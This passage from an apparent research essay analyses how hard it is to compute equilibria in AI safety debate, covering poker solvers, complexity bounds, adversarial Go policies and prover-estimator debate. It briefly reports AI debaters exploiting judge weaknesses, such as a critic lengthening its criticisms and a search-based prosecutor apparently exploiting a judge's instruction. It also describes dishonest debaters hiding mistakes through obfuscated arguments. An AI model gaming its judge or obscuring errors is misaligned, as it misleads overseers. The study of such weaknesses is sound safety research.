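Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It needs memory only in proportion to the number of infoset-actions. The program plays the game against itself many times. For every move at each information set, it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better the player would have done by always choosing that move there. The regret is "counterfactual" because the program weights each entry by the probability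 that the player would have reached that information set if they had been trying to, given the opponent's strategy and chance.

On the next pass, the program chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. If "yes" has a regret of 3 and "no" has a regret of 1, it says "yes" three quarters of the time. If no regret is positive, it chooses at random. The strategies it plays may keep changing, but their average approaches an equilibrium.

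Zinkevich and colleagues proved that after T passes a player's average regret is at most

Δ × I × √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs, I is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of moves at any of them. If both players' average regret is below some number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

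In the simultaneous toy debate, Δ is 1 if the payoff is the probability of winning, I is 5 and A is 2. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 500,000 passes over 16 leaves, or eight million leaf visits, which a laptop can do in moments. In the running example, I is about 10^4,000 and A is about 10^500, so the same guarantee takes about 10^8,504 passes over 10^5,000 transcripts. That makes about 10^13,504 visits, which is polynomial because it lies between the square and the cube of the tree's size.

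The bound is pessimistic. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version of limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10^12 game states, sampling random deals so that each pass visited only 18,496 of them. After 200 million passes, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. By then, even a perfect opponent within the simplified game could win less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Sampling reduced the work in each pass, but the total number of visits still exceeded the number of states.

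### What it took to solve limit hold'em

The full game of limit hold'em shows how much time and hardware this kind of computation takes in practice. Bowling and colleagues used 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They divided the game into 110,565 parts, and one pass over all of them took about an hour. After 1,579 passes and 68.5 days, they had used 900 core-years of computation and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

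The resulting strategy loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, on average over the two seats, to an opponent who knows it and plays perfectly against it. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially" solved when a lifetime of play is not enough to distinguish the strategy from a true equilibrium. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Even after that many hands, the player could not distinguish a loss smaller than about one thousandth of a big blind per hand from bad luck.

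They used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero. Suppose a move has built up a regret of −50 and then starts to gain 1 per pass. The original algorithm won't play the move for another 50 passes, while CFR+ tries it almost immediately. Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ has a guarantee of the same form as the original algorithm's. Applied directly to limit hold'em, that guarantee would require about 5 × 10^36 passes to reach one thousandth of a big blind, but 1,579 were enough. Zinkevich and colleagues note that poker allows a much tighter bound than the general one, but they don't claim anything close to this speed.

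At 2.1 gigahertz, 900 core-years is about 6 × 10^19 processor cycles, which is roughly the game's 3.6 × 10^13 infoset-actions raised to the power 1.5. One game is too little evidence for a general exponent, but the number of cycles was clearly far below the cube of the number of infoset-actions.

Storage was as much of an obstacle as time. Johanson calculated in 2013 that a standard implementation would need 523 terabytes, and he considered an exact solution impossible on conventional hardware of the time. The team cut this to 10.9 terabytes by storing less precise numbers, compressing them about 13 to 1, and dropping the average strategy because the current one turned out to be better. For no-limit hold'em, Johanson's figure is 1.09 × 10^138 yottabytes (a yottabyte is about 10^24 bytes), so savings of this kind would make no difference.

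Since then, nobody appears to have solved a larger hidden-information game that people play competitively. Programs have become very strong at no-limit hold'em and Stratego, but strong play does not require a near-equilibrium strategy for the whole game.

### How many tokens is that?

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a debate of two tokens has about 10^10 infoset-actions and a debate of three tokens has about 10^15, with limit hold'em in between. The table shows how much time and storage short debates would need if both grew in proportion to the number of infoset-actions, starting from the figures for limit hold'em.

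| Tokens in the whole debate | Infoset-actions | Core-years | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^10 | 0.25 | 3 gigabytes |
| 3 | 10^15 | 25,000 | 300 terabytes |
| 4 | 10^20 | 2.5 billion | 30 million terabytes |
| 5 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 3 yottabytes |

Each additional token requires 100,000 times as much computing power, which is nearly 17 doublings. If computing power doubled every two years, researchers would wait about 33 years for each token. Better algorithms help, but their effect looks small on this scale. Between Rhode Island hold'em in 2005 and limit hold'em a decade later, the number of information sets in the largest solved poker games grew by a factor of 3.5 million, which is equivalent to about 1.3 tokens.

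Pessimistic predictions about particular games have often been wrong. Bowling and colleagues quote Koller and Pfeffer, who wrote in the 1990s that computers were unlikely ever to solve full-scale poker. Better algorithms and more machines were enough for limit hold'em, but they can't overcome the physical limits on computation.

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits. If each operation could process one complete debate, the universe could by now have finished all debates of 24 tokens, about a sentence in total. If it had to store one bit per debate, it would run out of space at 18 tokens. No-limit hold'em also far exceeds that storage limit, at about 10^163 bits by Johanson's memory figure. Lloyd's estimate rises to 10^120 bits if gravity can store information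 too, which is still far too few for hold'em.

### The arithmetic of exponents

Better algorithms can reduce a solver's work to a smaller power of N, the size of the tree. At its best, alpha-beta search examines only about √N of N leaves, but for the running example that is still 10^2,500 leaves.

The table compares this saving with the running time of an algorithm that takes N² steps, for limit hold'em and for several of the earlier estimates of a ten-utterance debate. The square root applies only when turns alternate, so the limit hold'em row omits it.

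| Tree | N | √N | N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four key points to choose from at each turn | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^12 |
| Limit hold'em, infoset-actions | 3.6 × 10^13 | does not apply | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| One argument from the median Kialo tree at each turn | 2 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^36 |
| Likely text from an aligned model, B = 1.2 | 10^79 | 4 × 10^39 | 10^158 |
| Text as varied as human fiction, B = 12.9 | 10^1,112 | 10^556 | 10^2,224 |
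| Every possible text | 10^5,000 | 10^2,500 | 10^10,000 |

Any of these algorithms can solve the debate with four key points. With 68 arguments, the choice of algorithm determines whether the problem is easy or hopeless. Once the solver has to work with text instead of arguments, even the square root of the tree's size is too large, and knowing that an algorithm is polynomial no longer helps us judge whether a computer can finish.

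Suppose we allow 10^25 operations. This is a large but feasible amount, and the EU's AI Act uses it as the threshold of training computation above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. To solve the full running example within this budget, the number of operations would have to grow as N^0.005, the 200th root of the tree's size. Adding a token to the debate would then increase the computation by only 6%. Such a solver would have to skip almost all of the tree, which would be safe only if it used a lot of information about how the judge decides. Some learning methods have requirements that depend on the logarithm of the number of actions, and for these the arithmetic is very different.

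### Faster linear programming does not help

In November 2026, OpenAI's AI solved two linear programming problems that Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. This raises the question of whether the solutions change the outlook for large games.

Earlier polynomial-time methods, starting with Khachiyan's analysis of the ellipsoid method, took time that depended on the number of conditions, the number of unknowns, and the number of bits needed to write down the data. Longer numbers could increase the number of arithmetic operations and also make each one slower. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of operations depends only on the numbers of conditions and unknowns.

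The numbers in a debate's linear program are already short. A payoff may be 0, 1 or a share of eight votes, and the other entries are 0, 1 and −1. The program is hard to solve because it has about 10^4,500 unknowns and a similar number of conditions, and a strongly polynomial algorithm still has to handle all of them.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the region that the conditions allow. OpenAI's AI proved that in some regions the shortest path between two corners takes more than polynomially many steps. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited, because real simplex software doesn't follow this simple model and the smallest region in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Even the linear program in the running example has far fewer dimensions.

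### Measuring difficulty by the length of the rules

A game with short rules can have an astronomically large tree. The rules of a text debate consist of a list of tokens, limits on length and turns, and a judge. If the judge is a language model with 35 billion parameters, like one that Elasky and colleagues used, it takes up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the complete rules fit on a laptop.

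Complexity theorists usually measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, here the rules and the maximum length of a transcript. The number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with that maximum length, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tree is exponential by this measure.

Deciding who wins under best play is PSPACE-complete when turns alternate and the judge works in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means the problem is in the class and at least as hard as everything else in it.

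The toy debate shows why such debates can be so hard. Each of its four words can be treated as setting a variable to true or false. Alice sets the first and third, Bob sets the second and fourth, and the judge rules for Alice if the last two values match. Alice can win exactly when there is a first value such that, for every second value, there is a third such that, for every fourth, the last two are equal. She can't, because Bob chooses last and can make the last two values differ. A judge can check any other formula in the same way, and deciding whether statements of this form with many variables are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

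The problem is also in PSPACE, because backward induction can explore one transcript at a time. In the running example, a solver has to store the current 1,000 tokens (about two kilobytes), a little bookkeeping, and whatever the judge needs. It can determine who wins without storing a strategy for the whole tree. Memory is therefore not the obstacle it is in poker, but the solver may still have to go through 10^5,000 transcripts.

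Irving and colleagues use the same result to argue for debate. If both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, which is probably far more than it could settle alone. If debate does add this power, optimal play must be hard to find in general, because a computer with a fast general method for computing it from the rules could answer the same questions without a debate.

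This result is about the hardest possible judges. If the judge awards the win to whoever writes "yes" more often, the best strategy is obviously to write "yes" as often as possible, even though the tree still has 10^5,000 leaves.

Simultaneous moves and hidden information can make the problem harder. Suppose two debaters each submit one text at the same time and a short program picks the winner. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed in 1995 that computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that games over many rounds can also decide every problem in EXP if the judge questions each player in private, using random choices that the players cannot see. Koller and Megiddo's algorithm solves these games in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which is exponentially large, so they are no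 harder than EXP.

### Which lower bounds are certain?

Some limits follow from how the solver works and need no unproved assumption. For example, a strategy stored as a table needs an entry for every infoset-action pair. A solver that knows nothing about the judge and can learn the verdict only by submitting finished transcripts also faces a limit.

In the toy debate with alternating turns, such a solver needs at least four of the sixteen verdicts to be certain that Bob wins. It has to check that he wins against each combination of Alice's two words, because the judge might rule for Alice in any case it skips. In the running example, each debater speaks five times with 10^500 options each time, so a solver needs at least 10^2,500 verdicts to be certain of the result, whichever side wins. No search order can need fewer than this, which is the square root of the total number of verdicts and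 roughly what alpha-beta search achieves at its best.

The limit disappears if the solver can examine the judge's program, because it may then predict many verdicts at once. Lower bounds for such solvers are much harder to prove. Lance Fortnow wrote in a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, that researchers lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds unconditionally and have to rely on assumptions. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove the main assumptions soon, such as the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

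OpenAI's AI refuted both forms of the hypothesis in October 2026. The basic form held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by 2 to a power that grows as n × log log n / √(log n).

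| Lower bound | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A table for the running example with alternating turns has about 10^5,000 entries | nothing unproved |
| A solver that sees only verdicts needs at least 10^2,500 of them | nothing unproved |
| No polynomial-time method in the length of the rules finds the exact value of every simultaneous game | nothing unproved |
| No such method finds the winner of every alternating debate | P ≠ PSPACE, which is still open |
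| No method polynomial in the tree's size solves every game without perfect recall | P ≠ NP, which is still open |
| Solving games without perfect recall gets harder in a specific way as players forget more | the Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |

The bound for simultaneous games is unconditional because mathematicians proved in the 1960s that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. No one has proved the same for PSPACE.

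The last row comes from Carminati and colleagues, who published a few months before the refutation. They used a number k to measure how much information a player can forget. Assuming the hypothesis, they showed that no algorithm can run in time f(k) times a polynomial in the number of histories, where f depends only on k. Their conclusion may still be true, but it needs a new proof. It would not apply to debaters who can read the transcript, since they have perfect recall.

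Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds*, relied on a related hypothesis about a different problem to prove limits on how fast players can learn in games with three or more players. They also explain that no such limit can hold for two-player zero-sum games, because the linear program already solves those in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

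The refutation does not make debates fast to solve either. In 3-SAT, one solver chooses all the variables, whereas in a debate an opponent chooses half of them. Even for 3-SAT, the improvement is slight at these sizes. A transcript of 1,000 tokens contains about 16,610 bits. With that many variables, the factor log log n / √(log n) is about 0.7 using natural logarithms, and the formula omits a constant that could cancel the gain.

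## Does a tree this large rule out strong or near-equilibrium play?

A large game tree does not rule out strong play. Programs now beat the best human players at several games whose trees no computer could traverse. The number of ways to play a game is a poor measure of how hard it is to play well. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 pure strategies, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), yet a child can learn never to lose at it. Near-equilibrium play is a higher standard, and superhuman Go programs fall far short of it.

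### Strong play from a small part of the tree

AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is ahead. The network lets its search concentrate on a few promising moves and stop long before the end of the game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that no human player could have told AlphaZero which moves to make. Self-play worked because a computer can easily check who has won a finished game.

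Hidden information makes it harder to search only part of a tree. Brown and Sandholm show why with a coin toss in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Alice sees how the coin lands and either sells it or lets Bob guess. Selling is worth $0.50 to her if the coin shows heads and −$0.50 if it shows tails. If Bob guesses, she gains $1 when he is wrong and loses $1 when he is right. Bob's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, he should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the part of the game where he guesses is unchanged. A program that looked only at that part could not find the right strategy.

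Before play, Brown and Sandholm's poker program, Libratus, solved a simplified version of no-limit hold'em. During play, it recalculated the later part of each hand in finer detail, keeping the new strategy consistent with the original. It beat a team of four professionals in January 2017.

DeepStack, the poker program of Moravčík and colleagues, solves a small game from the current cards and bets before each action instead of storing a complete strategy. It looks at most four actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that, which reduces 10^160 decision points to no more than 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces them further to about 10^7, which one graphics card can handle in under five seconds. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, when professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

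A hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands, so a program can consider all of them. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has 10^535 possible states. The program DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play, without search (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

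*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add search. Its program, Ataraxos, uses a network trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples from these predictions and tests its options against them. Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

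Fog-of-war chess hides most of the opponent's pieces, so a player may be unable to tell apart a million positions, and sometimes a billion. Obscuro, the program in Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), keeps a list of the possible positions but analyses only a few hundred, chosen at random, on each move. It scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and also outplayed human opponents, including the top-ranked player. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid needed only a week on four GPUs to train a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

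These programs can cope with positions they have never seen because similar positions often call for similar moves. Language models also generalise in this way, so the size of a debate's tree need not stop them from arguing well. But debaters lack the exact rules that decide each game almost instantly. The simulator for Ataraxos runs millions of moves per second, and no person could judge debates nearly that fast. An AI judge could judge far more debates than a person could, but the debaters may learn to exploit its weaknesses. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' early training runs did this by writing longer and longer criticisms.

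A little search can help in a conversation too. Aryan simulated a trial with GPT-4o as prosecutor, defence and judge. One version of the prosecutor asked the first question the model produced, while the other compared ten simulated continuations before choosing a question. In 100 trials each, the first won 27% and the second 64%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But all the trials used the same fictional case, and the defence did no search. The judge also had instructions to lean towards guilt if the suspect answered vaguely about having been seen by witnesses, so the search may mostly have found a way to exploit that instruction.

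### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A program can beat every human and still have a weakness that the right opponent could exploit to beat it. Brown and Sandholm measure this by a strategy's exploitability: how much worse the strategy does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy does against its own.

In Go, an equilibrium strategy that played Black and White equally often would lose at most half its games to any opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversaries win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out without a computer's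 help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They trained the program on hand-constructed positions, trained it against a series of new adversaries, and changed its network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood adversaries freshly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the earlier "cyclic" attack, named after the ring of stones it involves.

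Poker programs differ widely in how easy they are to exploit. Moravčík and colleagues report that four older programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to a fairly simple attack, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Against DeepStack, the same attack lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. This does not prove that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Moravčík and colleagues did prove that DeepStack's basic method can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium, but the proof no longer applies once the program considers only a few bet sizes.

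We know less about how exploitable the newer programs are. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for a weakness, but he played only 20 games, far fewer than an adversary program could play in training. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that Obscuro's search is not always sound in theory, because some of the possibilities it leaves out could affect the best move.

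The difference between strong play and equilibrium play matters for debate because the argument that honesty wins applies to equilibrium play. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if equilibrium play always leads to the true answer. They also note that a Go match can count as a debate in which each move is an argument that the player has the better strategy. In such a debate, the adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained are debaters who use a trick to beat a far stronger opponent, even though the judge never makes a mistake. Training two debaters against each other would expose some of these tricks, but repeated training against new adversaries is one of the defences that failed in Go.

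### How much depends only on the logarithm?

A near-equilibrium strategy can be much simpler than an exact one. Suppose Alice and Bob each write one of 100,000 words at the same time, and Bob wins if the words match. In the exact equilibrium, Alice chooses from all 100,000 words with equal probability. But if she chooses in the same way from only 20 of them, Bob wins at most 5% of the time. Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that in some arbitrarily large games, every exact equilibrium uses every strategy.

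Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that every zero-sum game has simple strategies that are nearly optimal. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c pure strategies. A player can then get within ε of the best possible result by choosing at random from a list of k pure strategies, where k is just over ln(c)/(2ε²).

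The proof draws the list at random from the player's optimal strategy. For any one strategy of the opponent, the probability that the list does more than ε worse than the optimal strategy is at most e^(−2kε²). With k this large, that is less than 1/c. The expected number of opposing strategies against which the list falls short by more than ε is therefore less than one, so at least one list comes within ε of the optimal strategy against all of them.

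If each debater writes a single 100-token utterance, c is 10^500 and its natural logarithm is only about 1,151. With ε = 0.05, a list of about 230,000 utterances is enough. But the theorem shows only that such a list exists, and a debater would already need the optimal strategy to sample the list as the proof does.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies how quickly a program can learn to play a game with the help of an oracle, a black box that instantly gives the best single action against everything the opponent has done so far. Approximating the value of a game with N actions takes about √N steps with the oracle and about N without it. For 10^500 utterances, that is still 10^250 steps with the oracle.

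The same limit applies to regret, measured here against playing the single best action in every round. Chen and colleagues explain that if computation per round is polynomial in log N, total regret can reach about √N. Average regret per round may then become small only after more than √N rounds.

Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming a stronger oracle, which adds a random bonus to each action's score and then returns the action with the highest total. A player who always chooses the best reply to the opponent's past moves is predictable, and the random bonuses keep the opponent from exploiting this. The program cannot easily add the bonuses itself, because there is one for each of the N actions and the ordinary oracle accepts only a list of the opponent's moves.

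With the stronger oracle, an algorithm by Kalai and Vempala keeps total regret over T rounds to the order of √(T log N). For a single utterance, average regret falls to about 0.05 after 460,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. Chen and colleagues also consider a simplified debate in which only a few sentences are relevant enough to earn much reward. The algorithm learns to use those sentences almost exclusively, without a list of them in advance.

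These results count each call to the oracle as one step, although the oracle has to find the best of 10^500 texts. A language model used to write the strongest reply is an imperfect substitute for the oracle, and the theorem does not cover the effect of the model's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues used 100 reading-comprehension questions to test how randomness affects debates in which GPT-3.5 served as both debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage, and each debate lasted at most five rounds. The researchers added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters' word choice more random, or did both. When they did both, the judge answered a larger share of questions correctly (p = 0.045) and abstained less often (p = 0.035).

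This is weak evidence. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a change in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05. With three noisy versions and several outcomes to compare, one was also more likely to look significant by chance. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy, not how close the debaters were to equilibrium.

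### From one utterance to a complete strategy

In a debate with several turns, the N options are complete strategies. In the running example with simultaneous turns, each debater has about 10^(5 × 10^4,002) of them. The base-10 logarithm of that number is about 5 × 10^4,002, which is 500 times the number of the debater's information sets, so a bound that depends on log N is no better than one that depends on the size of the tree.

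Counting only reduced strategies helps little, because the last utterance can still depend on any of 10^2,000 combinations of the opponent's four earlier ones.

If every debater is a neural network of a fixed size, the number of possible strategies has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* allows the strategies to be language models of a given architecture and size. The logarithm of the number of strategies is then about as large as the number of weights in the network. A model with 35 billion 16-bit parameters has 5.6 × 10^11 bits, so there are at most 2^(5.6 × 10^11) such models.

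| What the opponent chooses | Number of options | Natural logarithm | Length of list for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-token utterance | 10^500 | 1,151 | 230,000 |
| A reduced strategy for the running example | 10^(5 × 10^2,002) | 1.2 × 10^2,003 | 2 × 10^2,005 |
| A network with 35 billion 16-bit parameters | 2^(5.6 × 10^11) | 3.9 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^13 |

A list of 8 × 10^13 networks is far too long to use, but that number is an upper bound, and a much shorter list might work. A more serious limitation is that the list protects a debater only against networks of this size. A larger model, or a person who has found a trick that no such network would use, could still exploit the debater. The oracle would also have to find the best of all these networks, while ordinary training finds only a good one.

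### Communication and cycles

Self-play can fail even when each new version of a program beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain extremely long cycles of this kind, whose length depends on how much the players can communicate.

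A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Such a game can have 2^n strategies, each with its own number, which the player sends in the opening moves. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

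Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player one half of the board, with 180 points to fill. Each player encodes a message in the order they fill those points. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode log2(180!), or about 1,094 bits, which confirms their figure of at least 1,000. Either player can still lose on purpose by resigning, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

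A similar calculation works for debate, where a 100-token utterance can carry about 1,661 bits. If the judge always rules against a debater who concedes in the last round, each debater can use the first four rounds to send 6,644 bits, about six times the figure for Go. However, the Go figure is only a lower bound, and longer games could carry much more. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake allow at least 36,000 bits, yet the program AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. The amount that debaters can communicate is therefore no reason to expect weak play.

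The strategies in these long cycles are weak because they lose on purpose whenever the table specifies a loss. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles matter less as players improve, and compare the resulting shape to a spinning top, which is wide in the middle and narrow at the top. They sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, and the games that people really play fitted this pattern. Training usually reached the strongest strategies once programs had to beat a large enough group of opponents instead of only the latest one.

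Colonel Blotto, a game designed for studying game theory, did not fit the pattern, because the number of different strategies a player needs to mix keeps growing as play gets stronger. Debate might resemble Blotto if the judge is easy to sway and every persuasive framing has a counter-framing that beats it. Even Go can have short cycles near the top. If an ordinary player can beat one of Wang and colleagues' adversaries but loses to KataGo, the three form a cycle.

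### Honest strategies that need no search

A proof that a simple strategy wins can also make it unnecessary to search the tree. In the toy debate with alternating turns, Bob wins by ending on a different word from Alice's, and this rule works just as well with 100,000 words and any number of rounds.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for honest strategies of this kind. In their version of debate, doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial computation, where the original theory might have required exponential computation. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, but the debate must be about something a person could check step by step, given enough time. If a model drafts a long contract, for example, the debaters narrow their dispute to a few passages, and the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of the contract's length.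 The proof covers every message the dishonest side could send, however many there are.

The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check it. Recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into smaller claims and examining only one of them at each stage, but it allows a dishonest debater to hide a mistake, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but finding a factor may be too hard for either of them. He knows that one of Alice's claims is false but can't tell which one to challenge.

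In prover-estimator debate, Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one to debate further and earns a reward if she shows that Bob's estimate was too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice has no reliable way to earn a reward from these estimates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob can always find suitable estimates with a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's. The amount depends on the number of smaller claims, the number of rounds and the precision required, not on how many texts the debaters could have written.

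An honest Alice can rely on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ, such that if each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug holds even if almost a sixth of all the studies are flawed. In this case ρ is 4. A long proof that fails if any step is wrong is much less stable, and Alice may lose even if her proof is correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem.

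Doubly-efficient debate assumes that self-play produces debaters who play to win and can predict human judgements well. Prover-estimator debate assumes that training reaches an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. The proof that Bob has a good strategy does not give a practical way to find it, because the procedure it uses requires the true answers.

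The equilibrium also has to be very precise. With ρ = 2 and an argument depth of d = 5, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if neither debater could gain as much as 0.00016 by changing strategy, on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof requires this precision, but less precise training might still be good enough in practice. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work, and Kenton and colleagues used simpler exchanges in their debate training. KataGo's training came nowhere near this precision, even though it had exact rules to decide every game.
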